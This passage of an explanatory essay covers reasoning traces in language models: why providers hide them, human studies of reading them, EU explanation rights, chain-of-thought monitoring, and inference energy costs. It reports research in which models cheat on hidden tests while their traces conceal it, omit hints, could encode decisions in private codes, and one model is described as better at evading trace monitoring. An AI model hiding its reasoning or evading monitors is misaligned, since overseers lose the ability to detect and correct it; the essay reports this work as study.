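Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so its maker can't easily hide the trace. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*, a guide for firms that host its open-weight models, tells them to return the full trace unless the request excludes it. OpenAI does not offer the full trace for the models it hosts itself.

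Developers who use GPT-6.2 Astra through OpenAI pay for every token of the reasoning trace but don't receive its text. They can see how many tokens it used, which ranges from a few hundred to tens of thousands. If the trace uses up the token limit, they may pay for it and get no answer. In a long conversation, their software can send earlier reasoning back to the model in an encrypted form that the model can use but the developer can't read.

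People can request a summary of the reasoning instead of the trace. OpenAI describes the summary as useful for "debugging and understanding the model's reasoning process", according to the forum thread *'concise' reasoning summary returns null since March 27*, which is about a fault that made the short version come back empty. The hosting company Vercel, which passes requests on to GPT-6 Astra, returns the summary in a field named "reasoning", where a developer could easily mistake it for the trace.

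On Claude 5 and later models, Anthropic hides the thinking text by default and gives developers a summary if they ask for one. For Claude 4 models, AWS says that a separate model writes the summary, that the first few lines are more detailed than the rest, and that customers who want the full trace have to contact their account team. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) reports that Google also appears to show a summary.

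When OpenAI launched o1, it explained in *Learning to reason with LLMs* why it hid the model's raw reasoning from users. It cited users' experience, competitive advantage and its plan to monitor traces for signs of misbehaviour. Monitoring works best if the model writes freely, so the company did not want to train the trace to follow its policies, and it did not want to show users the unpolished result. Anthropic's reason for showing summaries is less clear. In *The text in Claude Code’s “Extended Thinking” output*, an online discussion from June 2026, a commenter quotes a line, apparently from the company's documentation, that summaries keep the benefits of thinking "while preventing misuse". Another wonders whether Anthropic wants to stop rivals from training on the traces or to avoid complaints about text that nobody has vetted.

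### Why a summary adds a second question

Someone who reads a summary has to ask both whether it matches the trace and whether the trace is faithful. Suppose 100 answers follow a clue, 40 of their traces mention it, and the summariser keeps the mention in 30 of those. Then 70 summaries don't mention the clue, 60 because the trace left it out and 10 because the summariser dropped it. A user who can't see the traces can't tell these two cases apart.

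The summariser may also leave out abandoned attempts that would have warned a reader that the model was guessing. Lanham and colleagues cut traces short and put mistakes into them, but nobody can learn about the answer by doing the same to a summary, because the model that answered never reads it.

### Which step led to which?

Full access to the trace is not enough if people misread it. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) tested whether readers can tell which earlier sentence a later one depends on.

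The researchers took traces that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B had written for 15 simple mathematics problems. To find what caused a given sentence, they removed one earlier sentence at a time and had the model write the given sentence again, always choosing the most likely token so that chance played no part. If the new sentence clearly differed in meaning from the original, they counted the removed sentence as a cause. Each test question marked four earlier sentences, only one of which was a cause, and included the beginning of what the model wrote when that cause was removed.

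Eighty people with university degrees answered 50 of these questions. They were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and the best participant scored 48%. A background in science or technology, experience with AI, and time spent on a question made no difference. On half of the questions, at least 50% of the participants chose the same answer, but that answer was right only 40% of the time (the abstract gives 42%).

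One of the problems concerns James, who runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week. The trace reaches the sentence "Each sprint is 60 meters," and the options are earlier sentences that might have led to it. The right answer is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without that sentence, the model instead started to say what it should find first. Another option, an earlier sentence that gives the length of the sprints, looks like the more obvious source.

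This example also shows the limits of the test. The problem states the 60 metres, so the model could still find the number after the researchers removed the sentence that repeated it. The test therefore misses a sentence the model uses if the same fact is available elsewhere. It also counts a sentence as a cause if the sentence changes only what the model turns to next. Participants may have understood where the numbers came from and still failed to predict which sentences the test would count as causes.

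Even so, people who use a trace to work out how one thought led to another are likely to get it wrong. Participants scored 38% on R1's traces but only 21% on Qwen's, which is worse than guessing, so something in Qwen's text led them to the wrong sentences. Du and colleagues found that language models acting as judges often miss the decisive steps too.

### Clear to people or useful to models

A trace can help a model without being pleasant to read. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) compared usefulness and readability in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* They trained four small Llama and Qwen models to answer questions about which events happened at the same time. The training examples contained R1's traces, summaries of those traces, explanations written afterwards, or short correct derivations produced by a program.

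R1's traces gave the best accuracy for three of the four models, and the program's derivations did worse than the summaries and explanations. The researchers then recruited 100 people, 25 for each kind of text, and had each of them rate five examples from 1 to 5:

| Text | "I understood the reasoning" | Mental demand |
|---|---|---|
| R1's traces | 3.46 | 4.65 |
| Summaries of the traces | 4.55 | 2.87 |
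| Explanations written afterwards | 4.27 | 2.92 |
| Correct derivations by a program | 4.56 | 2.31 |

Most of the models learned best from the texts that people found least clear and most tiring. This result also makes the commercial motive for hiding traces somewhat more plausible, since a competitor could use them as training material.

Participants rated how clear a text felt, but nobody tested whether they had understood it. Their sense of understanding may have come from the text's length, because the summaries were limited to 100 words. Participants also rated "faithfulness", which here meant that the text had no gaps and agreed with the facts in the question, not that it matched the network's computation.

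Bhambri and colleagues conclude that developers should use traces to help the model and give users separate explanations. This would make the product easier to use, but a separate explanation could be as inaccurate as Claude's account of adding numbers by carrying the 1.

### Do traces help people catch mistakes?

Palod and colleagues gave high-school graduates difficult mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, along with R1's answers. The participants knew the subjects but could rarely solve the problems themselves. Each judged eight answers, four of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct verdict. There were 25 people in each of five groups:

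| What participants saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

The abstract describes traces as "persuasive but not informative" and reports that only the two-sided arguments helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. But in the table, people accepted more right answers and no more wrong ones with a trace, and their verdicts were correct as often as with the two-sided arguments.

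Each group judged about 100 wrong answers, so a seven-point difference, such as the advantage of the two-sided arguments over no explanation, could easily be chance. The 15-point rise in accepted right answers is more likely to be real. The study does show that traces gave very little protection, since people who read one still accepted more than half of the wrong answers.

Participants also said whether the text had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They found the argument for the answer helpful in 83% of cases, even though another model had written it afterwards, and the trace helpful in only 56.5%. When they found a trace helpful, they accepted the answer 87% of the time, but only 56% of their verdicts were correct. When they didn't, they accepted it 36% of the time, and 67% of their verdicts were correct. A trace that seems to make sense is therefore a poor reason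 to trust an answer, though readers may find it a useful warning when a trace makes no sense to them.

People do much better when the text is short and the mistake is in plain view. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, had GPT-5 write solutions in six formats and planted one error in some of them. Fifty participants had to find it:

| Format | Errors located | False alarms on correct texts | Preferred overall |
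|---|---|---|---|
| Plain step-by-step text | 95.5% | 7.7% | 22% |
| Series of subproblems | 90.5% | 20.8% | 22% |
| Majority choice among several solutions | 73.2% | 12.5% | 0% |
| Direct answer | 60.0% | 12.5% | 6% |
| Plan followed by solution | 57.1% | 19.2% | 26% |
| Reusable template, then solution | 52.2% | 17.4% | 14% |

Lim and colleagues stress that the most popular format did badly. But its lead in popularity over plain steps comes from two people out of 50, and each participant judged every format only once in this task, so the percentages rest on few cases. The errors also differed between formats, since only the subproblem and template texts had errors planted in general-knowledge questions. The 95.5% is still impressive, but these texts averaged fewer than four steps, so it is weak evidence about how people would do with a trace that runs to thousands of words.

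Omissions are harder to notice than contradictions or invented details. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, showed 800 people a model's moral judgement of a situation in a picture, with reasoning that the researchers had sometimes damaged. Each person saw one case and said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error. They reported an error in 69% of the texts with a contradiction and 66% of those with an invented detail, but in only 39% of those that skipped an important premise or step. They also reported an error in 15.5% of the undamaged texts.

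The wording may have lowered the figure for omissions, since a person could notice a gap without calling it a factual or logical error. But hint tests also find omissions, and a reader who doesn't know about the hint is even less likely to notice that the text leaves it out.

When the researchers added confident phrases such as "without doubt", the odds that a reader reported an error also fell by about 39%. If half of readers would otherwise report an error, about 38% would report it with the confident wording. The wording didn't make people say they trusted the system more, so a survey about trust would have missed the effect.

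In personal conversations, visible thinking can change how people feel about a chatbot. *Watching AI Think* (2026) compared a chatbot that showed no thinking with versions that displayed emotionally supportive or expert-sounding thoughts before replying. Participants differed between versions in how much they trusted the chatbot and how empathetic they found it. A company could choose such text for its effect on users, even if it didn't reflect what the network had computed.

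A model acting as the reader can also do worse when it is given more text. Exame (2026) reports a British test in which a monitor missed 19% of violations when it saw only an agent's actions and 51% when it also saw the full trace.

### Checking an answer without explaining it

Lim and colleagues' participants could check the steps for themselves, while most of Palod and colleagues' could not. Checking the steps does not require a faithful trace.

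Suppose a user asks whether 8,051 is a prime number. The model says no, because it equals 83 × 97, and its trace describes dividing 8,051 by one prime after another until 83 worked. The reader multiplies:

$$83 \times 97 = 80 \times 97 + 3 \times 97 = 7{,}760 + 291 = 8{,}051$$

The reader can also confirm that the factorisation is complete, because 83 and 97 are both prime. Neither is divisible by 2, 3, 5 or 7, and the square of the next prime, 11, is larger than both.

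The model may not have done the divisions written in its trace. It may have reproduced the factors from its training data, or it may have used the fact that 8,051 is 90² − 7², which equals (90 − 7) × (90 + 7). The answer is correct whichever method the model used. But the reader doesn't know which it was, and without an accurate explanation can't predict whether the model will factor the next number correctly.

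Some answers take more work to check. Confirming by division that 8,053 is prime, for example, means trying all 24 primes up to 89. A full trace is more useful here than a summary because it may list the remainders, and the reader can redo a few of the divisions or have a program redo them all.

Repeating a calculation can expose an unfaithful trace. In Lindsey and colleagues' cosine problem, a reader with a calculator would have got 0.755 instead of Claude's 0.8 and realized that something was wrong, without knowing what had happened inside the network.

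People can also check the premises in a trace. If the trace for a refused loan application includes a false claim that the applicant missed three payments last year, the applicant can disprove it with bank statements. The error is worth knowing about even if the model gave the payments no weight. But it doesn't show that the refusal was wrong, because a model can write a false step and then ignore it, as it did with the wrong hypotenuse in Barez and colleagues' example.

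A reader can check a proof in the same way as the multiplication, but has to follow every line. The proof doesn't have to be in the trace, because the model can write it out properly in its final answer. Hiding the trace therefore matters less to a user who wants to check a result than to one who wants to know how the model reached it.

Many decisions about people can't be checked the way the product 83 × 97 can. A reader can check the facts and arithmetic in a trace about a job application, but no calculation will confirm that the applicant deserved to be turned down. The applicant therefore needs to know what actually counted against them, and European law gives people some rights to find out.

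### Legal rights to an explanation

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers decisions with legal or similarly serious effects that computers make without human involvement. Under Article 15(1)(h), the person affected can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted this phrase on 27 February 2025 in Case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract because an automated assessment rated her as a poor credit risk, and she wanted to know why.

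The Court ruled that the company responsible must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data to reach the result. It must do so concisely and in terms she can understand, so that she can challenge the decision. Neither a complicated formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. But the Court said it could be enough to tell people how much different data about them would have changed the outcome. If a company objects that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests on both sides.

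A raw trace is poorly suited to this duty. It may run to thousands of words, and the experiments with hints show that it can omit the factor that decided the answer. A summary is shorter but can omit the same factor. A lender that uses a hosted model may not have the trace to hand over.

The lender could do better by running the model again. Suppose the model refuses an applicant who earns €2,000 a month. Because the model's answers vary by chance, the lender submits the same application 100 times and gets 94 refusals. It then changes only the income, to €2,400, submits the application another 100 times, and gets 8 refusals. Now it can tell the applicant that an income of €2,400 would very probably have changed the result, which is the kind of information the Court had in mind. This is the same method as a hint test, and it doesn't require reading a trace. However, it reveals only the influences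 that the lender thinks to vary, so it may still not explain the procedure as a whole.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation of decisions based on the output of certain high-risk systems, such as those for credit scoring, recruitment and access to public benefits. Anyone who believes such a decision has seriously harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights can ask the organisation that used the system what role it played and what the main elements of the decision were. The right applies even if a person makes the final decision, but only where other EU law doesn't already provide it.

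Article 86 appears, from its place in the Act, to have applied since 2 August 2026. But the Digital Omnibus, an amending law, has postponed the duties for high-risk systems of this kind until 2 December 2027, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). People may find Article 86 hard to use before then because it depends on the definition of those systems.

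No trace can fully answer a request under Article 86, because it doesn't record what the organisation did with the model's output. The organisation's own records would have to show whether an employee examined the case or approved the recommendation without reading it.

A trace could help explain the main elements of the decision if the employee uses it as a list of claims to check. For example, a loan officer might read in the trace that an applicant missed three payments, confirm this in the bank's files and refuse the loan for that reason. The missed payments are then a main element of the officer's decision, regardless of why the model mentioned them. If the officer accepts the model's recommendation without checking, the bank has no independent reason to report and still needs an accurate account of what influenced the model.

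## Does further training make the reasoning more or less informative?

Retraining a model may make its traces more or less informative. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why traces are often informative. A model has to write out steps to solve hard tasks, and it tends to write them out in ordinary language on easier tasks too, because it was trained on human text. Further training can weaken that tendency, and a more capable model has less need to write out its steps. The researchers, who come from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, therefore call the opportunity to read traces "fragile".

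### Scoring what a trace reveals

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) defines monitorability as how well a monitor can predict some property of a model's behaviour. This is a weaker requirement than faithfulness, because a trace can leave out most of what led to an answer and still show that the model cheated.

OpenAI built 13 evaluations with 24 test environments. In some, as in hint tests, the researchers change something in the prompt, and the monitor has to find evidence of the change in the trace. Others use problems with only a few possible solutions, and the monitor has to tell which one the model used. In the rest, the researchers can measure a property of the output directly, such as whether a program cheats on its tests, and the monitor has to predict that property.

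The accompanying paper, *Monitoring Monitorability*, scores the results by multiplying two rates:

$$\text{score} = \text{share of real cases detected} \times \text{share of other cases cleared}$$

A monitor that detects 80% of the cheating and clears 90% of the honest work scores 0.72. One that flags everything scores 0, and one that decides by coin toss scores 0.25.

Models scored higher when they reasoned for longer. In almost every setting, a monitor that read the trace did much better than one that saw only the model's actions and answers. The main exception was a test of whether models change their moral judgements to please the user, where the traces revealed very little.

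In Anthropic's hint tests, traces that didn't mention the clue were longer than those that did. Both this and OpenAI's result can be true, because Anthropic compared individual traces, while OpenAI compared sets of traces at different effort settings.

### Rewarding only the answer

Basic RLVR doesn't push a model to hide its reasoning, but it doesn't keep the reasoning readable either. Korbak and colleagues worry that human writing will influence models less as companies spend more on this training, and they cite earlier experiments in which models drifted away from legible English.

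OpenAI tracked its score over two of its largest reinforcement learning runs. The score rose early and then changed little, much as the hint-test scores in Chen and colleagues' experiment levelled off. Two runs are a small sample, and OpenAI says much longer runs could still lower the score.

The early rise also depends on the training data. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) tested several model families and found that varied problems and examples of following instructions were important to the gain. Very hard problems brought almost no gain, and allowing longer texts in training could reduce it even when performance improved. The study suggests that traces become more informative partly because the model comes to use a narrower set of reasoning patterns.

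### Rewarding short traces

Long traces cost money, so developers have a reason to reward short ones. In the pencil problem, a model needs to write little more than 48, 33 and 11. Mentioning that the answer key also gives 11 would add tokens without making the answer more likely to be right, so a reward for brevity discourages it.

In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-OSS-120B on science questions for 200 rounds with a penalty for length. On GPQA Diamond, the average trace shrank from about 71 sentences to 24. Another language model rated each trace from 0 to 4 for how much of the necessary reasoning it contained and how easily a person could follow it. The combined rating fell from 3.79 to 3.48.

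The loss is small given that the trace is only a third as long. But the rating model could assess only whether the text contained enough reasoning to reach the output, not whether the network had used that reasoning.

### Rewarding traces that look good

A developer might also reward traces for sounding careful or for containing nothing objectionable. This may change the text without changing the decision. If a grader penalises every trace that mentions an answer key, the model can avoid the penalty by ignoring the key or by using it without mentioning it.

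OpenAI tries not to grade traces during reinforcement learning, but it discovered that it had accidentally done so with several models, including GPT-5.4 mini. It found no clear loss of monitorability, though it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. It expects that enough pressure of this kind would reduce monitorability. In Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, the reviewer wrote that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the accident would otherwise have caused.

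Hiding the trace from the grader doesn't fully prevent training from making it less informative. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* shows that rewarding safe-looking answers can still have this effect. The same network writes both the answer and the trace, so a style it learns for one can spread to the other. A safe-looking trace also makes a safe-looking answer more likely, so training reinforces both. Two countermeasures tested in the paper gave a better combination of monitorability and performance than ordinary training.

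### Larger models need fewer written steps

A larger network does more computation per token, so it can do more of the work in its internal states. To measure the effect, OpenAI trained a family of models, the largest with about 100 times as much initial training computation as the smallest. It then gave them all the same reinforcement learning problems and compared them at different effort settings.

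A small model that wrote a long trace could be nearly as capable as a large model that wrote a short one, and it was easier to monitor. OpenAI uses the term "monitorability tax" for the extra computation and slightly lower capability that come with choosing the small model. Its size is uncertain because OpenAI trained each model only once and the medium-sized one did not fit the trend well.

OpenAI returned to the question in November 2026 with *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* Inc. Russia reports that the study covered models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra. It used two indirect measures: how well a model solves problems without a reasoning trace, and how well it can change its trace when told to, which OpenAI calls controllability.

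Models did better without a trace if their base model was better at predicting the next token (had a lower perplexity). Some changes to the architecture also helped. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase controllability.

The logarithm of perplexity is the average of $-\log p$, where $p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* puts this average at about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for the company's recent models. If these are natural logarithms, the typical value of $p$ rose from about 37% to 40% and then to more than 45%.

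OpenAI warns that both measures are "imperfect proxies" for monitorability. A model that can solve a problem without writing may still write out its reasoning, and one that can change its trace may do so only when told to. According to Inc. Russia, models with more control over their traces were not always better at avoiding detection. OpenAI still concludes that traces will become harder to monitor as models become more intelligent.

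### GPT-6 Astra and its successor

By then OpenAI had already reported, according to The Stack, that the traces of its released model GPT-6 Astra contained less evidence of misbehaviour than those of earlier models. Astra often wrote "shorter CoTs that often omit or weaken the evidence the monitor needs", and more of its traces were empty or nearly empty.

Astra's reasoning was also much more controllable than that of earlier models. According to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*, Astra followed instructions to change its reasoning in 60.9% of cases when the trace was around 1,000 tokens long, compared with 16.1% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking.

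OpenAI said it was confident that Astra's new architecture had not caused the decline, which accompanied an improvement in the model's ability to do tasks without writing out its reasoning. But the November study found that some architectural changes improve that ability, so the new architecture may have contributed. Outsiders can't tell how much it contributed because they can't retrain Astra with the old design.

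Later models have not reversed the trend. The system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, describes the model as "better at evading chain of thought (CoT) monitoring in some tests" than GPT-6 Astra.

### Reasoning without words

Astra's architecture attracted attention because it sends internal states through some of its layers more than once. Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* explains the idea with a network of four layers. An ordinary pass runs through layers 1, 2, 3 and 4. If the network runs layers 2 and 3 three times, the order becomes

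$$1 \to 2 \to 3 \to 2 \to 3 \to 2 \to 3 \to 4$$

The pass now contains eight layers of processing, but the network still writes only one token at the end. In the pencil problem, it might compute 48 in one iteration of the loop and 33 in the next, without writing either number.

A more radical design feeds the state from the top of the network back to the bottom in place of a token, repeating until the problem is solved, so the model might not have to write any steps. The blog post calls this "neuralese recurrence" and says that developers can't yet train models to reason this way without limit, partly because models learn how to reason from human text.

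Internal states can also carry much more information than words. A token chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 conveys at most $\log_2 100{,}000 \approx 17$ bits, whereas a state consists of thousands of numbers.

Reasoning without writing words can take less computation because each written token requires another full pass through the network. A network with 100 layers runs 1,000 layers to write ten tokens. If it could do the same work in one pass by running half of its layers three times, it would run only 200. But looping adds computation to each token. If a model loops on every token and this doubles the computation per token, it saves computation only if it writes less than half as much text.

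The reader loses the intermediate results. If the model gets 46 for 4 × 12 inside the loop, nobody can spot the error in the text, and researchers have no written step to delete or replace. They have to rely on probes and similar tools, which so far recover only part of what a network computes.

The more computation a model can do between one written token and the next, the more of its reasoning a reader can miss. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, defended Astra by saying that its depth of computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. As Astral Codex Ten explains the argument, a loop of that size is no worse for a reader than a network with twice as many ordinary layers. That comparison is reasonable, but it doesn't show that the extra depth is harmless, because adding ordinary layers also lets a model do more without writing.

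Designers could instead train models to write out more of their reasoning. *Architectures for Increased Externalisation of Reasoning* proposes doing this by training a model to end its passes early when the next token is easy to predict, which leaves less computation available inside each pass.

### Rewarding traces that carry information

Anwar and colleagues propose a different remedy, a separate stage of training that rewards traces for being informative about the output. For a prompt $x$, a trace $T$ and an output $Y$, they use the conditional mutual information:

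$$I(T;Y\mid x) = H(Y\mid x) - H(Y\mid x,T)$$

Here $H$ is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. $H(Y\mid x)$ is a reader's uncertainty about the output after seeing only the prompt, and $H(Y\mid x,T)$ is their average uncertainty after also reading the trace.

Suppose a model approves a loan application in half of its runs and refuses it in the rest. Before reading the trace, you have one bit of uncertainty about the decision. If the trace always makes the decision clear, it removes all of that uncertainty and so carries 1 bit of information. If the model writes the same general remarks either way, the trace removes none and carries 0 bits. If the trace points to the actual decision 90% of the time, about 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, so it carries about 0.53 bits.

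To turn this into a reward, the researchers have the model write $n$ traces and outputs for each prompt. They then compare how likely each output is after its own trace with how likely it is, on average, after all $n$:

$$r_i = \frac{1}{|y_i|}\left[\log p(y_i\mid x,t_i) - \log \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} p(y_i\mid x,t_k)\right]$$

where $|y_i|$ is the length of the output. Say that one trace leads to approval 90% of the time and another only 10% of the time. An approval after the first trace has a probability of 0.9, compared with an average of 0.5, so the reward for a one-token output is $\log_2(0.9/0.5) \approx 0.85$ bits.

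A model could earn this reward with a private code, such as writing "blue" before every approval and "green" before every refusal. The word would carry a full bit of information, but a reader who didn't know the code would learn nothing from it. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026), an earlier paper by the same team, shows that mutual information is necessary but not sufficient for monitoring. To discourage codes, the new method penalises the model if a given trace starts to lead to different outputs than before. It also concentrates on the least informative traces, and it uses no monitor that the model could learn to satisfy.

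The team first tried to repair the version of GPT-OSS-120B that it had trained to write short traces:

| Questions | Original rating | After 200 rounds of shortening | Share of loss recovered | Share of token savings kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 3.79 | 3.48 | 56.3% | 80.2% |
| MMLU-Pro | 3.96 | 3.87 | 42.4% | 82.2% |
| AIME | 3.87 | 3.63 | 23.6% | 72.5% |

*Monitorability Is Trainable* claims in its abstract that the method recovers "most or all" of the lost monitorability, but two of these three rows show a smaller recovery.

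The second repair was harder. The researchers had trained a small Qwen model to write programs that passed the visible tests but often failed hidden ones, and its traces concealed the problem. A monitor detected only 1.4% of the cheating. After the new training it detected 37.4%, while false alarms rose from 2.9% to 3.9%. The share of programs that cheated fell from 86.3% to 26.6%, mainly because the model switched to traces that led to correct code. Much of the benefit therefore came from better behaviour, and the monitor still missed most of the remaining cheating.

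The method also helped models that nobody had deliberately damaged. On three safety benchmarks, monitors became 3 to 11 percentage points more accurate at predicting from part of a trace whether the response would be safe. On GPQA Diamond, the share of traces with at least one consequential passage, as Du and colleagues define it, rose from 41.9% to 45.5%. That rise is within the margin of error, and the average trace also grew from 71 sentences to 115.

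Anwar and colleagues have not yet shown that the method works on naturally occurring failures in stronger models, or that the gains survive further training. The reward also provides little signal when the output is nearly certain. If a model always gives the same output to the pencil problem, $H(Y\mid x)$ is zero and even a perfectly accurate trace carries no information by this measure.

A high score also doesn't mean that the trace reveals the cause of the answer. Suppose a prompt contains a hint that the answer is B, and the model follows it in half of its runs. In those runs, it argues convincingly for B and never mentions the hint. The trace carries a full bit of information about the answer because a reader can predict the answer perfectly from it. The reward therefore gives the model no reason to mention the hint.

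## Why does a reasoned answer need more computing, and how much energy does it take?

Every token in a trace takes another pass through the network, which uses computing time and electricity whether or not a reader learns anything from the trace. Writing out the three sums in the pencil problem takes a few dozen passes, and a reasoning model that checks its work can easily use several hundred.

Studies give the energy in joules or watt-hours (Wh). One watt-hour is 3,600 joules, which is what a 10-watt lamp uses in six minutes.

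### Reading the whole model for every token

Data centres usually run language models on graphics processors (GPUs), which can do many multiplications at once. The model's parameters, or weights, are stored in memory chips beside the processor, and the GPU has to fetch them before it can use them. When the model reads a question, the GPU can fetch the weights once and apply them to all the tokens together. When the model writes, each token depends on the one before, so the GPU has to fetch the weights again for every new token.

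Suppose a model has 70 billion weights of 2 bytes each, or 140 GB in all. An H100, one of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs, holds 80 GB and can read 3.35 TB per second from its memory, a rate known as its memory bandwidth. Eight H100s together can read 26.8 TB per second, so for each token they need at least

$$\frac{140\ \text{GB}}{26{,}800\ \text{GB/s}} \approx 0.0052\ \text{s}$$

That limits them to about 190 tokens per second for a single user, no matter how fast they multiply.

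In *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs*, Yang and Armour (2026) ran a Llama model of this size on eight H100s, one request at a time. The GPUs drew 3.2 kilowatts and used 33 joules per token, so they generated about 97 tokens per second. Fetching the weights therefore took at least half the time.

A comparison of two GPUs also suggests that memory bandwidth affects energy use. The H200 has more memory bandwidth than the H100 but a lower peak rate of arithmetic. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (Vellaisamy, Lam and colleagues, 2026) reports that three small reasoning models, given the same questions on both GPUs, used 17–28% less energy per question on the H200. The two machines also differed in their power limits and other parts, so bandwidth may not be the only reason.

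The usual way to reduce the energy per token is to serve many users at once, in a group called a batch. The GPU fetches the weights once and uses them to write the next token for every user in the batch. With 100 users, each one's share of the 140 GB is 1.4 GB. A GPU also draws some power even when it does little work, and a full batch spreads that power over more tokens. When Yang and Armour served one request at a time instead of keeping the machine full, the energy per token rose 6.6 times on average.

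### Why long traces leave room for fewer users

Sharing works well for the weights, but each user also needs some memory of their own. In every layer, the network computes two lists of numbers for each token, a key and a value, which later tokens use when attention draws on it. The software stores these lists in the KV cache so that it doesn't have to compute them again in every pass. The space needed for each token is

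$$2 \times \text{layers} \times \text{key-value heads} \times \text{head dimension} \times \text{bytes per number}$$

The 2 stands for the key and the value. Attention runs in several parallel parts called heads, and the head dimension is the length of the list that each one stores. A model with 80 layers, 8 key-value heads, a head dimension of 128 and 2 bytes per number, which is the shape of Llama 3.1 70B, needs

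$$2 \times 80 \times 8 \times 128 \times 2 = 327{,}680\ \text{bytes} \approx 0.33\ \text{MB}$$

A conversation of 500 tokens then takes up 0.16 GB, and one with a trace of 10,000 tokens takes up 3.3 GB.

Eight H100s have 640 GB of memory. If the weights take 140 GB and the software needs another 50 GB, 450 GB remains for caches. That is enough for about 2,700 conversations of 500 tokens but only about 137 of 10,000 tokens. At the same writing speed, each long answer also occupies its space for 20 times as long. If memory were the only limit, the machine could finish 400 times as many short answers as long ones in an hour. The real gap is smaller because the GPUs would run out of arithmetic capacity before they reached 2,700 conversations.

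The GPU has to read the caches as well as store them. With 137 users at 500 tokens each, one pass reads 140 GB of weights and 22 GB of cache, or about 1.2 GB for each token it writes. When the same users reach 10,000 tokens, it reads about 4.3 GB per token, and most of that is cache. Over a whole trace of $N$ tokens, the total amount of cache read grows with

$$1 + 2 + \dots + N = \frac{N(N+1)}{2}$$

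so a trace twice as long requires about four times as much cache reading.

Manohararajah and Thangarasa (2026) measured this effect on an Nvidia B300 in *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token*. They are designing a chip to compete with GPUs, so they have a reason to make GPUs look wasteful, but their measurements fit the calculation well. They ran a small Qwen model with about 2 GB of weights and gave each user a context of about 16,000 tokens, which needs a 1.9 GB cache. Each additional user lengthened a pass by 0.28 milliseconds. Reading that user's cache at the B300's full bandwidth would take 0.23 milliseconds, which explains most of the increase.

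Serving 16 users at once instead of one cut the energy per token from 0.99 to 0.35 joules but tripled each user's wait for a token. Adding more users would save little more energy, because 30 of the 32 GB read in each pass was already cache. With a single user, however, reading from memory took only about a quarter of the time. Manohararajah and Thangarasa attribute most of the rest to software and scheduling, so memory bandwidth is not always the limit on a small model's speed.

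### The same model with thinking on and off

Researchers can measure what thinking adds by running one model twice on the same questions and hardware, with thinking off and then on. Yang and Armour made 44 such comparisons in a study of 86 open-weight models and model versions. Their seven benchmarks covered mathematics, science, programming, general knowledge, following instructions and using tools. They kept the machines fully loaded with requests and measured only the energy used by the GPUs.

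Thinking multiplied the energy by 3.7 on average. It raised the median score by 4.5 points, but eight of the 44 pairs scored lower with thinking on. Nvidia's Nemotron models gained a median of 20.6 points, while Alibaba's Qwen models lost 0.7.

Limits on output length explain much of the difference. The benchmarks allowed between 4,000 and 32,000 tokens and counted any answer cut off by the limit as wrong. Thinking raised the share of answers that hit the limit from 3% to 17%. For the four Qwen set-ups that lost the most, the share was between 25% and 62%, so those models often used the energy but ran out of tokens before they could answer.

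Yang and Armour also reran four models with limits of up to 128,000 tokens. The last tokens of these long outputs took 2.0 to 4.9 times as much energy as the first ones. As the caches grew, the machine could work on only 19–37% as many requests at once, but the GPUs still drew 78–94% of their original power. The energy per token is

$$\text{energy per token} = \frac{\text{power}}{\text{tokens per second}}$$

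so if the power falls to 90% of its earlier level while the output falls to 30%, each token costs 0.9 ÷ 0.3 = 3 times as much. In a public service, where requests arrive at different times, one person's long trace would also take memory away from other people and make their tokens more expensive.

Each token can take more energy as the output gets longer, even if the number of users stays the same. Vellaisamy and colleagues had an 8-billion-parameter Llama model write 16 outputs at a time. The average energy per token was 0.55 joules for outputs of 128 tokens and 2.36 joules for outputs of 8,192. This test may overstate the increase because it ran without FlashAttention, a more efficient way to compute attention. In a separate test, FlashAttention cut the energy by 13% with short contexts and by as much as 52% with longer ones.

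### Why other studies get 1.2 or 30

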